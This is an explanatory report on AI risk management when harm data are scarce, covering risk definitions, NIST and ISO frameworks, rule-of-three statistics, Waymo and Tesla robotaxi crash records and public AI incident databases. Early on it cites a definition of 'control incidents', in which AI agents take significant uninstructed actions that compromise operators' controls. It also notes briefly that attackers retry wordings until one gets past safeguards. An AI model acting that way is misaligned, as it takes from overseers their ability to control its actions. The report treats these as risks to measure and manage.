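# Managing AI risk when there is little data on harm

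## Why AI harm data are scarce and what risk management needs from them

Risk management means working out what could go wrong with an activity, how likely that is, how bad it would be, and what to do about it. Airlines, hospitals and power companies usually start from a record of past losses. A car insurer, for example, can estimate what nineteen-year-old drivers will cost from what earlier ones cost. For artificial intelligence (AI), companies, insurers and legislators have to make decisions with a record that is often short or lopsided, and for some harms empty. Nobody has a full count of the dangerous medical advice that chatbots give, and the catastrophes that most alarm some researchers have not happened. Developers also replace their systems so often that much of the existing record concerns products no longer on sale.

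### Hazards, incidents and risk

Suppose a company sells an AI system that answers questions about doses of medicine. The system sometimes gets a dose wrong, and this unreliability is a *hazard*, something that could cause harm. The *harm* is the damage to somebody, here the poisoning of a patient. If a patient follows a wrong answer and falls ill, that is an *incident*. If a pharmacist spots the mistake in time, it is a *near miss*, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. To turn a count of incidents into a rate, the company also has to know the *exposure*, the amount of use over which harm could have occurred. The company should respond very differently to ten poisonings in ten thousand answers than to ten in ten billion. A *base rate* is how often an event has happened in comparable past circumstances, such as how often pharmacists gave out wrong doses before the system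 existed.

People also call it an incident when an AI system breaches a limit meant to prevent harm, even if nobody gets hurt. For example, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a control incident as one in which AI agents, systems that act on their own, take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The guide comes from NIST, NSA and CISA, the US agencies for technical standards, signals intelligence and infrastructure security. ("Super intelligence" is the agencies' current term for AI.) Laws tend to define incidents more narrowly.

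The word *risk* needs more care. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reduced a risk analysis to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? Each scenario s that the analyst can think of gets a likelihood p and a consequence x, and the risk is the whole set of these triplets:

R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …, (s_N, p_N, x_N)}

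For the dosing system, one triplet might have a parent giving a child an adult dose as the scenario, once in two million answers as the likelihood, and a week in hospital as the consequence. Kaplan and Garrick use the term "hazard" for the scenarios and consequences without the likelihoods. Much AI risk analysis gets only as far as the hazard, because people can describe scenarios and make a reasonable guess at the damage but have no record from which to estimate the likelihoods.

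Kaplan and Garrick preferred to describe risk with a curve that gives the chance of exceeding each level of damage, rather than with the common shorthand "probability times consequence". Under that shorthand, a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths equals the certainty of one death, though hardly anyone would treat them alike. They answered critics who complained that no list of scenarios is ever complete by adding an "other" category for everything nobody has thought of. The analyst then estimates the probability of that category, based partly on the fact that nothing in it has happened yet.

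Public attempts to estimate AI risk mostly measure what models can do. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) argues that a capability is a hazard, or source of risk, and not itself a risk. A high score on a hacking test doesn't show how many people would attempt an attack, whom they would target, or how much the victims would lose. Capability thresholds, the levels of measured ability at which some developers have promised to add safeguards, have the same problem because they set limits on a hazard rather than on the risk itself.

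### Where a framework needs data

The general template for risk management is *Risk management* (2018), better known as ISO 31000, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO confirmed this edition in 2023 and now lists it for revision. Its American counterpart for AI is the *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), a voluntary guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Version 1.0 is still current, though NIST is revising it. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity programmes and climate change. NIST added a profile for generative AI in July 2024 and released a concept note for a critical infrastructure profile in April 2026.

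The framework has four functions. "Govern" covers policies and responsibilities and applies to the other three, "map", "measure" and "manage", which correspond roughly to the steps in ISO 31000.

| Step | ISO 31000 | NIST framework | Data that the step presupposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify | Risk identification | Map | Past incidents and near misses that suggest scenarios |
| Analyse | Risk analysis | Map, Measure | Counts of events, exposure, size of losses |
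| Compare with a limit | Risk evaluation, against criteria chosen beforehand | Measure, Manage | An estimate in the same units as the limit |
| Treat | Risk treatment | Manage | Evidence that a safeguard lowers the rate or the damage |
| Monitor | Monitoring and review | Measure, Manage | A continuing count of events and of use |

Risk management depends most clearly on records of past harm at the analysis step. Under Map 5.1 of NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), organisations document the likelihood and size of each impact based on expected use, past uses of AI in similar contexts, public incident reports, outside feedback "or other data". Most of these sources are records of past events. *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, by the US privacy group EPIC, also lists testing a system under conditions similar to those of past known incidents as an action for the "measure" function, which testers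 cannot do when there are no known incidents.

Comparing risk with a limit is even harder. NIST wants organisations to show that the remaining risk does not exceed what they have decided to tolerate. The makers of the dosing system may decide to accept no more than one serious poisoning a year, but they cannot tell from a laboratory accuracy score alone whether the system stays within that limit.

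NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the framework, acknowledges that experts have not agreed on robust ways to measure AI risk, and that laboratory measurements may differ from what happens in operation. Some risks stay latent at one stage of a system's life and grow later. A system that takes over human work needs a human baseline for comparison, which is hard to establish because the system does the work differently. The chapter also warns that failure to measure a risk does not imply that the risk is high or low.

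NIST offers little to replace measurement. It advises organisations to document the risks they cannot measure and to consider ways of tracking risks that have no metric yet. This is sound practice, but it does not provide an estimate of how likely a harm is. NIST also acknowledges that a risk management framework may not yet be readily applicable where people cannot settle how much AI risk to tolerate.

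General-purpose systems make the early steps harder as well. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that most AI standards date from when systems were narrow, built for one task. The makers of a dosing system can list the ways in which its intended use might go wrong. A general-purpose model will attempt almost anything, so its uses have no such boundary, and most organisations do not systematically list the ways in which people could misuse it. The standards also differ on what risk is. ISO 31000 defines it as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, including good effects, while ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide for writers of safety standards, defines it as the probability and severity of harm. Under the ISO 31000 definition, a developer could manage every threat to its own objectives and still leave the public exposed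 to harm.

### Why the record is thin

Some harms are too new to have a record. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, took the example of AI help with chemical and biological weapons. He found no case studies of such incidents and no statistics from which to estimate a frequency, because the worry concerned systems that did not exist yet. He concluded that companies should adopt rough precautions early and revise them often; how far legislators should do likewise is in dispute. (Karnofsky discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic, an AI developer, and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and its competitor OpenAI.)

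Data can also be scarce because the worst accidents are rare, even when a technology is old. Kaplan and Garrick reprint an estimate for a thousand-mile rail shipment of spent nuclear fuel. The chance of an accident whose fallout gives at least one person at least the smallest dose considered is about 1.2 in 100,000. At that rate, we would expect one such accident in about 85,000 shipments, which is too many to run just to test the estimate.

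AI developers keep replacing the system under observation, a problem that railways mostly avoid. If a fault causes one serious accident a year on average, a model with that fault has about a 61% chance of causing no such accident during six months in service. Its successor's record then starts from zero. The two records can validly be combined only if the successor has the same fault and the fault causes accidents at the same rate, and nobody knows whether that is true.

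Even when events come to light, data on exposure, meaning how much a system is used, may be missing. NIST notes that developers often have no information about how people may use their systems. Anyone can run a model with downloadable weights on a private machine, and the developer never learns how often they ran it.

Harm is also hard to attribute. Suppose a bank clerk refuses a loan after reading an AI-written summary that left out half of the customer's income. One investigator might blame the model, another the bank that relied on it, and a third the clerk who did not check the summary. The number of cases in a database of AI harms depends on such judgments. NIST observes that the people in charge of one part of an AI system's life often cannot see the other parts. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin on a May meeting of more than 400 participants, still lists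 evidence collection and the division of responsibility among developers, deployers and users as future work.

Some events are also missing from the record because the people who know about them keep quiet. If an AI office assistant deletes a client's files, for example, the firm may restore a backup, apologise and tell nobody else, since it has nothing to gain from publicity. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend notifying the government of control incidents and sharing information publicly, but both practices are voluntary. The record is therefore biased as well as incomplete, because the events that become public are likely to be the newsworthy ones.

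When people cause harm on purpose, old data also become outdated because a successful defense gives attackers a reason to change their methods. For example, a company's filter may stop every fraudulent email in last year's collection, but the fraudsters can see which emails no longer get through, and they write different ones.

Finally, precautions can prevent the harm that would have shown they were needed. Before 1 January 2000, programmers repaired software that stored years as two digits. Little went wrong on the day, and people still disagree about whether the repairs averted a disaster or the danger was always small. An AI developer that blocks questions about dangerous viruses faces the same problem, because the absence of an attack is equally consistent with the block having worked and with it having been unnecessary. A comparison group without the block would settle the question,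 but the potential harm is too grave to justify creating one.

### Uncertainty without known odds

In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished "risk", where people know the probabilities from calculation or a long record, from "uncertainty", where they do not. Roulette involves risk because players can calculate the odds. Whether somebody will use a new kind of AI system to attack a power grid within five years is uncertain in Knight's sense, because there is no set of similar cases from which to estimate a frequency.

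It also helps to separate chance variation from ignorance. Nobody can reliably predict the next toss of a fair coin, even after watching a thousand others. If the coin may be bent, the observer also doesn't know how often it lands heads, and more tosses reduce that ignorance. Kaplan and Garrick used "frequency" for how often something would happen over a long run of trials and "probability" for a degree of belief. An analyst can then assign probabilities to frequencies, for instance by saying she is 90% confident that the dosing system errs no more than once in 10,000 answers. Touzet and colleagues think the uncertainty about advanced AI is largely ignorance. They attribute it to the lack of historical data, outsiders' limited access to the models, and a way of building them that leaves even the developers without a blueprint. They expect this ignorance to last as long as developers build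 models this way.

Specialists disagree about whether to quantify risk when data are lacking. Kaplan and Garrick argue that people who refuse to use probability because they lack data misunderstand its purpose, since statistics is the science of handling data and probability is the science of handling the lack of data. Budish (2021), in *AI's Risky Business*, takes nearly the opposite view, preferring qualitative judgements reached through open political discussion. He argues that certainty about AI is an illusion because the technology changes quickly and works differently from place to place, and because its greatest risks concern things like justice and fairness. He reviewed prominent sets of AI principles, found that about a third invoked risk, and judged that none adequately explained how to measure it under uncertainty.

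Budish is persuasive about fairness, which has no unit of measurement. He is less persuasive about poisonings and power cuts, where somebody has to decide how much to spend on prevention, and that decision implies a rough number even if nobody writes it down. But he is right that numbers can give false comfort, because a guess of 0.3% looks the same as a measurement of 0.3%. Expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting probability estimates from specialists, is one attempt to make such guesses more reliable.

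### What a clean record is worth

Often the only data come from tests in which nothing went wrong. By the *rule of three*, if n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

The derivation is short. Let every trial have the same unknown probability p of failing. A single trial goes well with probability 1 − p, so all n go well with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a clean run would be a remarkable stroke of luck. Allow luck of one in twenty and no more, and solve for the p at which a clean run is exactly that lucky:

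(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n, because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small.

If the company asks its dosing system 1,000 questions and every answer is correct, the upper bound on the error rate is 3/1,000, or 0.3%. If the public asks a million questions a day, that perfect test result is still compatible with 3,000 wrong doses a day. To lower the bound to one wrong dose a day, the company would need three million test questions without an error. One error in the original 1,000 would have raised the bound to about 0.47%.

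The same reasoning gives a value to the empty "other" category, which covers catastrophes that nobody has thought to list. Mass public use of chatbots began at the end of 2022, and the four years since can be treated as four trials without such a catastrophe. The 3/n shortcut is too crude for so small an n, but the exact equation gives an upper bound of 53% on the yearly probability of one. The absence of a catastrophe is evidence, as Kaplan and Garrick insisted, but so far it rules out very little.

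The 95% means that if the true failure rate were above 0.3%, fewer than one in twenty such test runs would show no failures. It does not mean that there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 0.3%. That probability also depends on how plausible each rate was before the tests began. Bayes' theorem combines these prior beliefs with the test results. It multiplies the prior probability of each possible rate by the probability of the results at that rate, then rescales the products so that they add up to one.

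A convenient way to write down the prior belief is a beta distribution, in which the weight on each rate p is proportional to p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1). Its average is a/(a + b), and holding it is roughly like having already seen a failures in a + b trials. The probability of n clean tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, so multiplying it in leaves a alone and raises b to b + n. The new average is a/(a + b + n). Three people who watch the same 1,000 clean tests can therefore come away with quite different estimates:

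| Belief before the tests | Average rate before | Average rate after | 95% probability that the rate is below | Expected failures a day at a million uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every rate equally likely (a = 1, b = 1) | 50% | 0.10% | 0.30% | about 1,000 |
| Similar systems failed about once in 10,000 (a = 1, b = 9,999) | 0.01% | 0.009% | 0.027% | about 90 |
| The previous version failed 10 times in 1,000 (a = 10, b = 990) | 1% | 0.50% | 0.78% | 5,000 |

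The person with no opinion beforehand reaches almost exactly the answer that the rule of three gives. The other two people's answers differ by a factor of 55, though neither has made a mistake. Kaplan and Garrick held that two rational people with the same total information must reach the same answer. Even if that is true, an engineer who watched the previous version fail and a customer who has read only the brochure have different information, so their answers can rationally differ.

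More testing without failures lowers both people's estimates but does not settle their disagreement. After a million clean tests, the person who began with no opinion expects one failure in a million uses, and the person who remembers the previous version expects ten. Further clean tests will not remove this tenfold difference, because a changes only when a failure occurs. The difference therefore depends on each person's initial judgment, which is a serious limitation when even one occurrence of the harm would be too many.

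This arithmetic assumes that the tests resemble real use, and they may not. Suppose that all 1,000 test questions concerned adults, but 5% of real questions concern children, and the system gets a tenth of those wrong. The test would show no failures, and the rule of three would give a ceiling of 3,000 failures a day, but the public would receive 5,000 wrong answers a day. More generally, Touzet and colleagues argue that observing a model in the laboratory is unlikely to settle how it will behave elsewhere.

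The trials may also not be independent. If the 1,000 questions were really 50 questions, each worded 20 ways, and the system tends to get all the wordings of a question right or all wrong, the company has closer to 50 trials and a bound of about 6%. The graders also have to notice failures, and if they catch only half, the bound doubles.

The rule is least useful against people who are looking for the failure. Testing with random questions estimates an average failure rate, but an attacker tries one wording after another until something gets past the safeguards, and can then post it where others will copy it. Among people who want the harmful answer, the failure rate may by then be close to 100%, whatever it was across a thousand random questions.

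## Self-driving cars and the miles needed to show they are safe

When developers began testing self-driving cars on American roads, nobody could say how often the cars would kill people, because the cars had not driven enough miles to measure it. They have since driven hundreds of millions of miles, which has provided much of the missing data.

### How far is far enough

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the American research institute RAND, calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to prove itself. They took the human death rate as 1.09 per 100 million miles. Suppose a self-driving fleet kills nobody. How far must it go before we can be 95% confident that its death rate is no worse than the human one? This is the rule of three again, with each mile as a trial:

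p = 1.09 / 100,000,000 = 0.0000000109

n ≈ 3/p = 3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would need twelve and a half years to drive the required distance. A single death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles, according to a statement by Paddock quoted in GlobalSpec.

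It takes far longer to show that the cars are safer than human drivers. If they are 20% safer, showing it would take about 5 billion miles, or about 225 years of driving by the same hundred cars. Over that distance, human drivers would kill about 55 people and the safer cars about 44. A difference of 11 deaths is roughly the smallest that chance would not easily explain. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before the cars went on sale.

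In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, the safety engineer Peter Bishop (2016) suggested counting crashes instead of deaths, because crashes are more common. He pointed out that seat belts and airbags stop many crashes from killing anyone, and that driverless cars would still have them. If about the same share of crashes is fatal as before, a developer can measure crashes and infer the deaths. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reprints RAND's rates for human drivers, which include 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. Measured against that rate, 1.6 million miles without a crash would be enough. No large fleet will go that far without a crash, so in practice somebody has to count the crashes and compare the rate with that of human drivers.

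### The Standing General Order

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, made crash reports compulsory in June 2021 with its *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021). The agency served the order on 108 companies, according to Inside Global Tech (2021). The order covers automated driving systems, which can do all of the driving in at least some conditions, and driver assistance that steers and controls speed while a human supervises.

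NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the current version, took effect on 16 June 2025. A company must report a crash, regardless of fault, if the system was on during the crash or the 30 seconds before it. The report is due within five days if someone is killed or taken to hospital, a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user is hit, or an airbag deploys. For automated driving systems, the five-day deadline also applies if any vehicle needs towing. Companies must report less serious crashes of these systems monthly if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, the car struck something, or it was the only vehicle in the crash. Late or untruthful reports can lead to fines of $27,874 a day for each violation, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

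NHTSA has changed the deadlines and scope of its crash reporting order more than once. *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes* (Walters and Watkins, 2023) describes how the second amendment gave companies five days to report less serious crashes but kept the one-day deadline for the worst. The third amendment extended the five-day deadline to the worst crashes as well. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) explains that the one-day rule kept companies' staff on call at weekends, although the agency often did not follow up for several days. The agency also dropped the monthly reports in which companies confirmed that nothing had happened, and has asked to extend the scheme for three years.

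The third amendment also makes counts of minor crashes hard to compare over time. Earlier versions of the order covered every crash of an automated driving system. A company no longer has to report a crash in which another driver nudges its stationary robotaxi and leaves a $500 scratch. As the order is worded, this holds even if a passenger complains of a sore neck, as long as nobody goes to hospital. The new rules may therefore account for part of any fall in reported minor crashes since June 2025.

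The order requires companies to report crashes but not how far their fleets drive, so calculating a crash rate depends on companies volunteering their mileage.

### What Waymo's miles can settle

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, publishes its mileage. Its latest peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers, by Kusano and colleagues in 2025, covers 56.7 million driverless miles. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), the researchers sorted crashes into eleven types and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* gives the reduction in suspected serious injuries as 85%.

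Waymo has since used the same methods on 271.3 million miles, driven in five metropolitan areas up to June 2026. It multiplies its mileage by a human crash rate for the same areas to get the number of crashes that average drivers would have had. Its published percentages and differences imply these counts:

| Outcome | Waymo's crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval for the reduction |
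|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag set off in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

The intervals account for chance in Waymo's crash counts. With average luck, a fleet that had three serious crashes might have had anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8, and even 8.8 is far below 58. The human rates are based on billions of miles, so chance hardly affects them.

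The improvement varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected for human drivers, and injured pedestrians in 7 crashes, compared with 93 expected. They had only about half as many front-to-rear collisions as expected, 88 instead of 169. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, and a robotaxi can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

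Waymo has driven enough miles to settle how its cars compare with human drivers on injuries of any severity, and on serious injuries and deaths combined, but not on deaths alone. Waymo acknowledges this and gives no separate count of deaths. By the end of June it had driven almost exactly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but that distance proves little about deaths. If none of the three serious crashes killed anyone, the upper bound on Waymo's death rate is 1.10 per 100 million miles, about the same as the human rate of 1.09. With one death the upper bound is 1.75, and with three it is 2.86.

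Injuries are an imperfect proxy for deaths, which is how Bishop proposed using them, because the ratio of mild to severe crashes is not fixed. The human benchmark has about 18 injury crashes for every serious one. Waymo has 61, though with so few serious crashes the true figure could be as low as 21. This difference favours Waymo, but the ratio of serious injuries to deaths might not. Head-on collisions are especially deadly, and Waymo had 9 that set off an airbag against an expected 13, a difference that chance could explain. A robotaxi fleet may also fail in ways that human drivers don't, for example if a software fault makes every car misread the same junction. Still, with 95% fewer serious crashes, Waymo is unlikely to have a higher death rate than human drivers, because serious and fatal crashes often differ only in speed or luck.

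Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about the kinds of fatal crashes that human drivers have, but not about crashes that only a robotaxi would cause, since the sample contains none.

### Problems with the comparison

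NHTSA estimates that 32% of crashes that cause injury are not reported to police, and Waymo raises the injury rate for human drivers to account for this. Without the correction, the expected number of injury crashes falls from 1,024 to about 700, and the reduction falls from 82% to 74%, which is still large. In a September 2026 statement, Waymo called its data "unequivocal" and said that at least 841 people had avoided injury. The figure is nearer 510 without the correction, so "at least" is too strong. Waymo does not correct the human rates of airbag deployment and serious injury, which probably makes human drivers look somewhat safer than they are.

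Insurance claims offer a partial check, because the owner of a damaged car has a reason to file a claim whether a person or software was driving the other car. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo to compare claims over 25.3 million miles. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo's cars had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than human-driven cars. Compared with recent models that have modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so having newer cars explains little of the gap. Comparing Waymo only with sober, attentive drivers might narrow the gap more, but nobody records how many miles such drivers cover.

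The human crash rate also depends on whether it is measured for traffic as a whole or for each car. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, traffic as a whole has had one crash in 200 miles, but each car has had one in 100. A robotaxi company counts every crash that its own cars are in, so Waymo compares itself with the human per-car rate. The figure of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is closer to a rate for traffic as a whole, which makes the 275-million-mile target somewhat too strict for a fleet.

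Roads differ even more than drivers do. On Waymo's benchmark, people in San Francisco have 6.7 injury crashes per million miles and people in Phoenix fewer than 2, so a national average would be misleading. Waymo leaves out motorways and weights the human rate by the neighbourhoods where its cars drive. Late-night driving is more dangerous, but Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day because the records of human mileage are annual averages. Its five areas also get little snow, and Quartz (2026) adds that the cars keep to urban roads that the company has mapped beforehand. The results are therefore weak evidence of how safe the cars would be on a snowy motorway at night.

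The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American car insurers, did its own comparison of Waymo and human drivers over roughly 50 million miles. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singled out Austin as the exception, yet Waymo's own page shows 84% fewer injury crashes there. Researchers who use different outcomes and benchmarks can reach different answers for the same city, even when they agree that Waymo has fewer crashes overall.

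The car itself keeps changing as well. Waymo pools the crashes of all its software versions, because splitting them up would leave too few in each group. An earlier edition of Waymo's page, covering 170.7 million miles to December 2025, allows a rough test of whether newer software does worse. On the 100 million miles added since then, the cut in injury crashes works out at about 83%, against 82% before. The count of serious crashes was three at both dates, though human drivers would have had about 20 more in the meantime. (Waymo lists a case as "unknown" if it can't get the police report in time, so the latest count may rise.)

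A faulty update could still go unnoticed in six months of pooled data, but milder crashes are common enough that they could reveal one within a week. Waymo now drives nearly 4 million miles a week. If an update made its cars only as safe as the average human driver, they would have about 15 injury crashes in a week instead of two or three, and the company would notice. They would probably have one serious crash or none, too few to reveal the problem. To decide whether an update is safe before anybody rides in it, Waymo relies on tests and a safety case, a written argument backed by evidence, rather than on its crash record.

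### Tesla's missing miles

Tesla's robotaxi service falls under the same federal order, but outsiders have much less information about it. *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (Compton, 2026) reports a claim the company made on an earnings call in July 2026. Even if "notable" covers every injury, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 8 injury crashes per million miles. The rate for human drivers in Austin is 3.25 on Waymo's benchmark, so an average driver would have a 29% chance of covering 380,000 miles without an injury crash.

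Tesla launched its Cybercab, a purpose-built robotaxi, in September 2026. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, gives a total of eight crashes in its first two months. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* adds that four happened in driverless service at no more than about 8 kilometres an hour, while both of the crashes with reported injuries happened in high-speed tests with a driver on board. Whether eight crashes is a good or bad record depends on how far the cars drove, which NHTSA's crash-reporting order does not require Tesla to disclose. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the opening document for a petition about speeding in school zones, estimates that there are 1,000 Tesla robotaxis, but that number does not show how far they drove.

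Companies may also ask NHTSA to keep three parts of a crash report confidential: the software version, whether the car was within the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, describe how such redactions limit what the public can learn about deaths in Teslas using driver assistance, a separate product that a human supervises. Tesla does not redact everything, however. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* reproduces a readable account from September 2026 of a robotaxi in Dallas hitting a pothole at about 29 miles an hour and a passenger reporting that they sought medical care.

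### Why the method does not transfer easily to other AI

Waymo's record became informative because miles are easy to count and are roughly comparable between robotaxis and human drivers. A chatbot's developer can count the questions that reach its own servers, but not those that people ask downloaded copies. Questions also vary in risk, and one about a recipe carries almost none of the risk of one about insulin.

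Researchers could also compare self-driving cars with human drivers, because police forces and highway departments had been recording crashes and traffic for decades. There is no comparable record of how often doctors, relatives and search engines give harmful medical advice, so knowing a chatbot's error rate would not show whether it made patients better or worse off.

The Standing General Order then required every operator to report crashes, even those that caused only minor damage. Legislators have begun to require reports of serious incidents with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, but not of everyday mistakes.

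Finally, common minor crashes provide information about rare fatal ones because both are the same kind of event at different severities. The same is true of harms from some uses of general-purpose AI. A system that answers questions about medicines may give slightly wrong doses and deadly ones for the same reasons, so its developer could learn about the deadly errors by recording the smaller ones. But the developer would learn almost nothing from a thousand wrong doses about whether the same model would help someone grow a dangerous virus, because that depends on different knowledge, different safeguards and a person who intends harm.

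## Public databases of AI incidents

Robotaxi companies must report their crashes, but the makers and users of most other AI systems do not have to report failures. The public learns about these failures mostly from journalists, and three projects turn that coverage into databases.

### How entries get in

The oldest of the three is the AI Incident Database, which covers harms and near misses from AI systems in use. Its founder writes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) that he began work in late 2018 because AI companies kept repeating one another's mistakes, while airlines had long kept a shared record of theirs. Anyone can submit a press report. Volunteer editors review it and merge all reports of the same event into a single numbered entry. In October 2025 the database held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public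 Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026). By mid-November 2026 the entry numbers had reached 1,828, though they are only a rough guide to the total.

The *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), uses software instead of volunteers. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. AI then writes a summary of each event and the reasons for its label. In early December 2026 the monitor listed about 19,565 entries, up from about 17,629 in mid-September, an increase of about 25 a day.

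Many entries in the OECD's database describe no harm. The OECD uses "hazard" for an event that could plausibly lead to harm, and its software treats a warning as an event. Six of the nine entries dated 2 December 2026 were hazards. One was Elon Musk telling interviewers that AI could wipe out humanity, and another was the Greek prime minister warning students about deepfakes, AI-made fakes of real people.

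The third project, the MIT AI Incident Tracker, takes its entries from the AI Incident Database and uses a large language model to classify them by cause, type of risk, severity of harm and risk level under the EU's AI Act. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a small test in which two specialists separately classified ten incidents. Their agreement on severity scored only 0.31, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Several models matched the specialists' eventual consensus at least that closely, but this is a low standard. The best model reached the human standard on the AI Act's risk levels only after the researchers had rewritten its instructions using the same ten incidents.

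### What the rising counts mean

The number of recorded AI incidents is rising by every count. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reported that the AI Incident Database grew by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that by October 2025 the year's total had already passed that of 2024. Malicious uses such as scams had risen eightfold since 2022, while reports of discrimination fell in 2025. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, systems that generate video, voices or images now account for about half of reported incidents. The OECD notes, however, that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. That could mean that AI is getting safer, or only that newspapers are publishing more stories about other AI topics, such as companies' share prices.

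The editors' choices also affect the totals. *AI Incident Roundup* listed 101 new entries for August to October 2025 (Atherton, 2025) and 148 for May to July 2026 (Atherton, 2026). The 148 include some older incidents, such as a wrongful arrest from 2021. At least 15 concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people, because Atherton noticed some faked election videos there and then searched the local press for earlier cases. Atherton warns that such clusters partly reflect what the editors were researching and should not be taken as measures of how often harm occurs.

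Even with perfectly consistent editors, a count of reports would combine three quantities:

reports = exposure × harm rate × share reported

Suppose a database receives 100 reports of harmful conversations with a chatbot in one year and 300 in the next. Meanwhile, use of the chatbot doubles, and the share of harmful conversations that get reported rises from 10% to 20%.

| | First year | Second year |
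|---|---|---|
| Reports | 100 | 300 |
| Share reported | 10% | 20% |
| Harmful conversations (reports ÷ share reported) | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| All conversations | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Harm rate | 0.100% | 0.075% |

Reports have tripled to 300 and the number of harmful conversations has grown by half, but the harm rate has fallen by a quarter. If people had still reported only 10% of harmful conversations, the 300 reports would mean 3,000 harmful conversations, and the harm rate would have risen by half. So whether the chatbot became safer or more dangerous depends on the share of harmful conversations that people report, which nobody has measured.

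Specialists can't be sure whether the share of AI incidents that gets reported is rising or falling. Atherton told Booth that the rise in incidents partly reflects greater media scrutiny of AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) also says that attention inflates the count, but suggests that a second effect is probably much larger: individual failures lose their news value as AI becomes routine. Both could be right about different harms. The first lawyer to cite a court case invented by a chatbot made headlines, but such citations probably won't once they are common.

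Self-driving cars allow a rare test of how well press coverage tracks events, because California requires companies that test them on public roads to report every collision within ten days. Abraham and colleagues compared those reports with the self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. The state recorded up to 22 collisions a month, while the database never had more than four incidents in a month. The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.12, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. Allowing for late press coverage raised it only to 0.20, which chance could explain. The database had no incidents in over half of the months, though California had at least one collision in every month.

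The comparison is slightly unfair because the database also includes incidents outside California and some involving Teslas under human supervision. Counts as small as zero to four also vary a lot by chance. But if the press cannot track crashes on public streets, it is unlikely to be better at tracking harm from private conversations with AI.

### Compulsory reports and a common form

A legal duty to report does not by itself produce good data. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires manufacturers to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions involving medical devices. *A General Framework for Governing Marketed AI/ML Medical Devices* (Babic et al., 2025) examined these reports for AI-enabled devices that reached the market from 2010 to 2023. It found 943 reports for 823 devices, but a handful of products accounted for nearly all of the reports, so most devices had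 none.

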